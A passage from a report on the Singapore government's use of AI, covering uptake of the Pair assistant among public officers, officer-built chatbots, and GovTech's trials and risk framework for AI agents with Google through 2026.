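Use of Pair has grown quickly since Chan left. In 2024 it had 55,000 users among public officers, about half of them active, according to GovTech's Chang Sau Sheong, whose figures Roy Choudhury reported in *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo (2025) said that about a third of Singapore's 150,000 public officers used it regularly by August 2025. That November, MDDI (2025) put the share at about 80 per cent, but this counted everyone who had ever used Pair. The share of regular users is a better measure of how far Pair has changed officers' work.

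Officers have also built their own chatbots for narrower jobs, such as answering questions about staff policy or purchasing rules. They had created about 18,000 by August 2025 and more than 20,000 by November, including any bots no longer in use. In October 2025 the government made a course on AI's potential and limits compulsory for all officers.

The government has since begun to test AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. In August 2025 Teo announced a sandbox, or controlled trial, in which GovTech and Google Cloud would test them for public services. She asked what permissions agents should have, when a person should be involved and who should be accountable if something went wrong. GovTech was also trying agents for routine cybersecurity work and for searching large sets of policy data. Its framework for managing agents' risks starts from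 what an agent can do, such as run code or open a government database, and lists technical controls teams can apply. GovTech says people retain oversight of all AI-assisted decisions that affect citizens.

In May 2026, MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* announced a wider agreement covering health research, education, business and AI safety. It also described a paper by Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency on the agent trials, which gives advice on using agents for tasks such as testing software and applying for social assistance. Google had supplied a tool for the trials, so the paper isn't an independent evaluation. MDDI traces the partnership back to the 2022 agreement but doesn't mention Chan.

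In October 2026, the government and Google extended their work to security, as Siew (2026) reported in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*. Singapore is to get Google's latest AI tools for stopping scams and fixing weaknesses in online systems.
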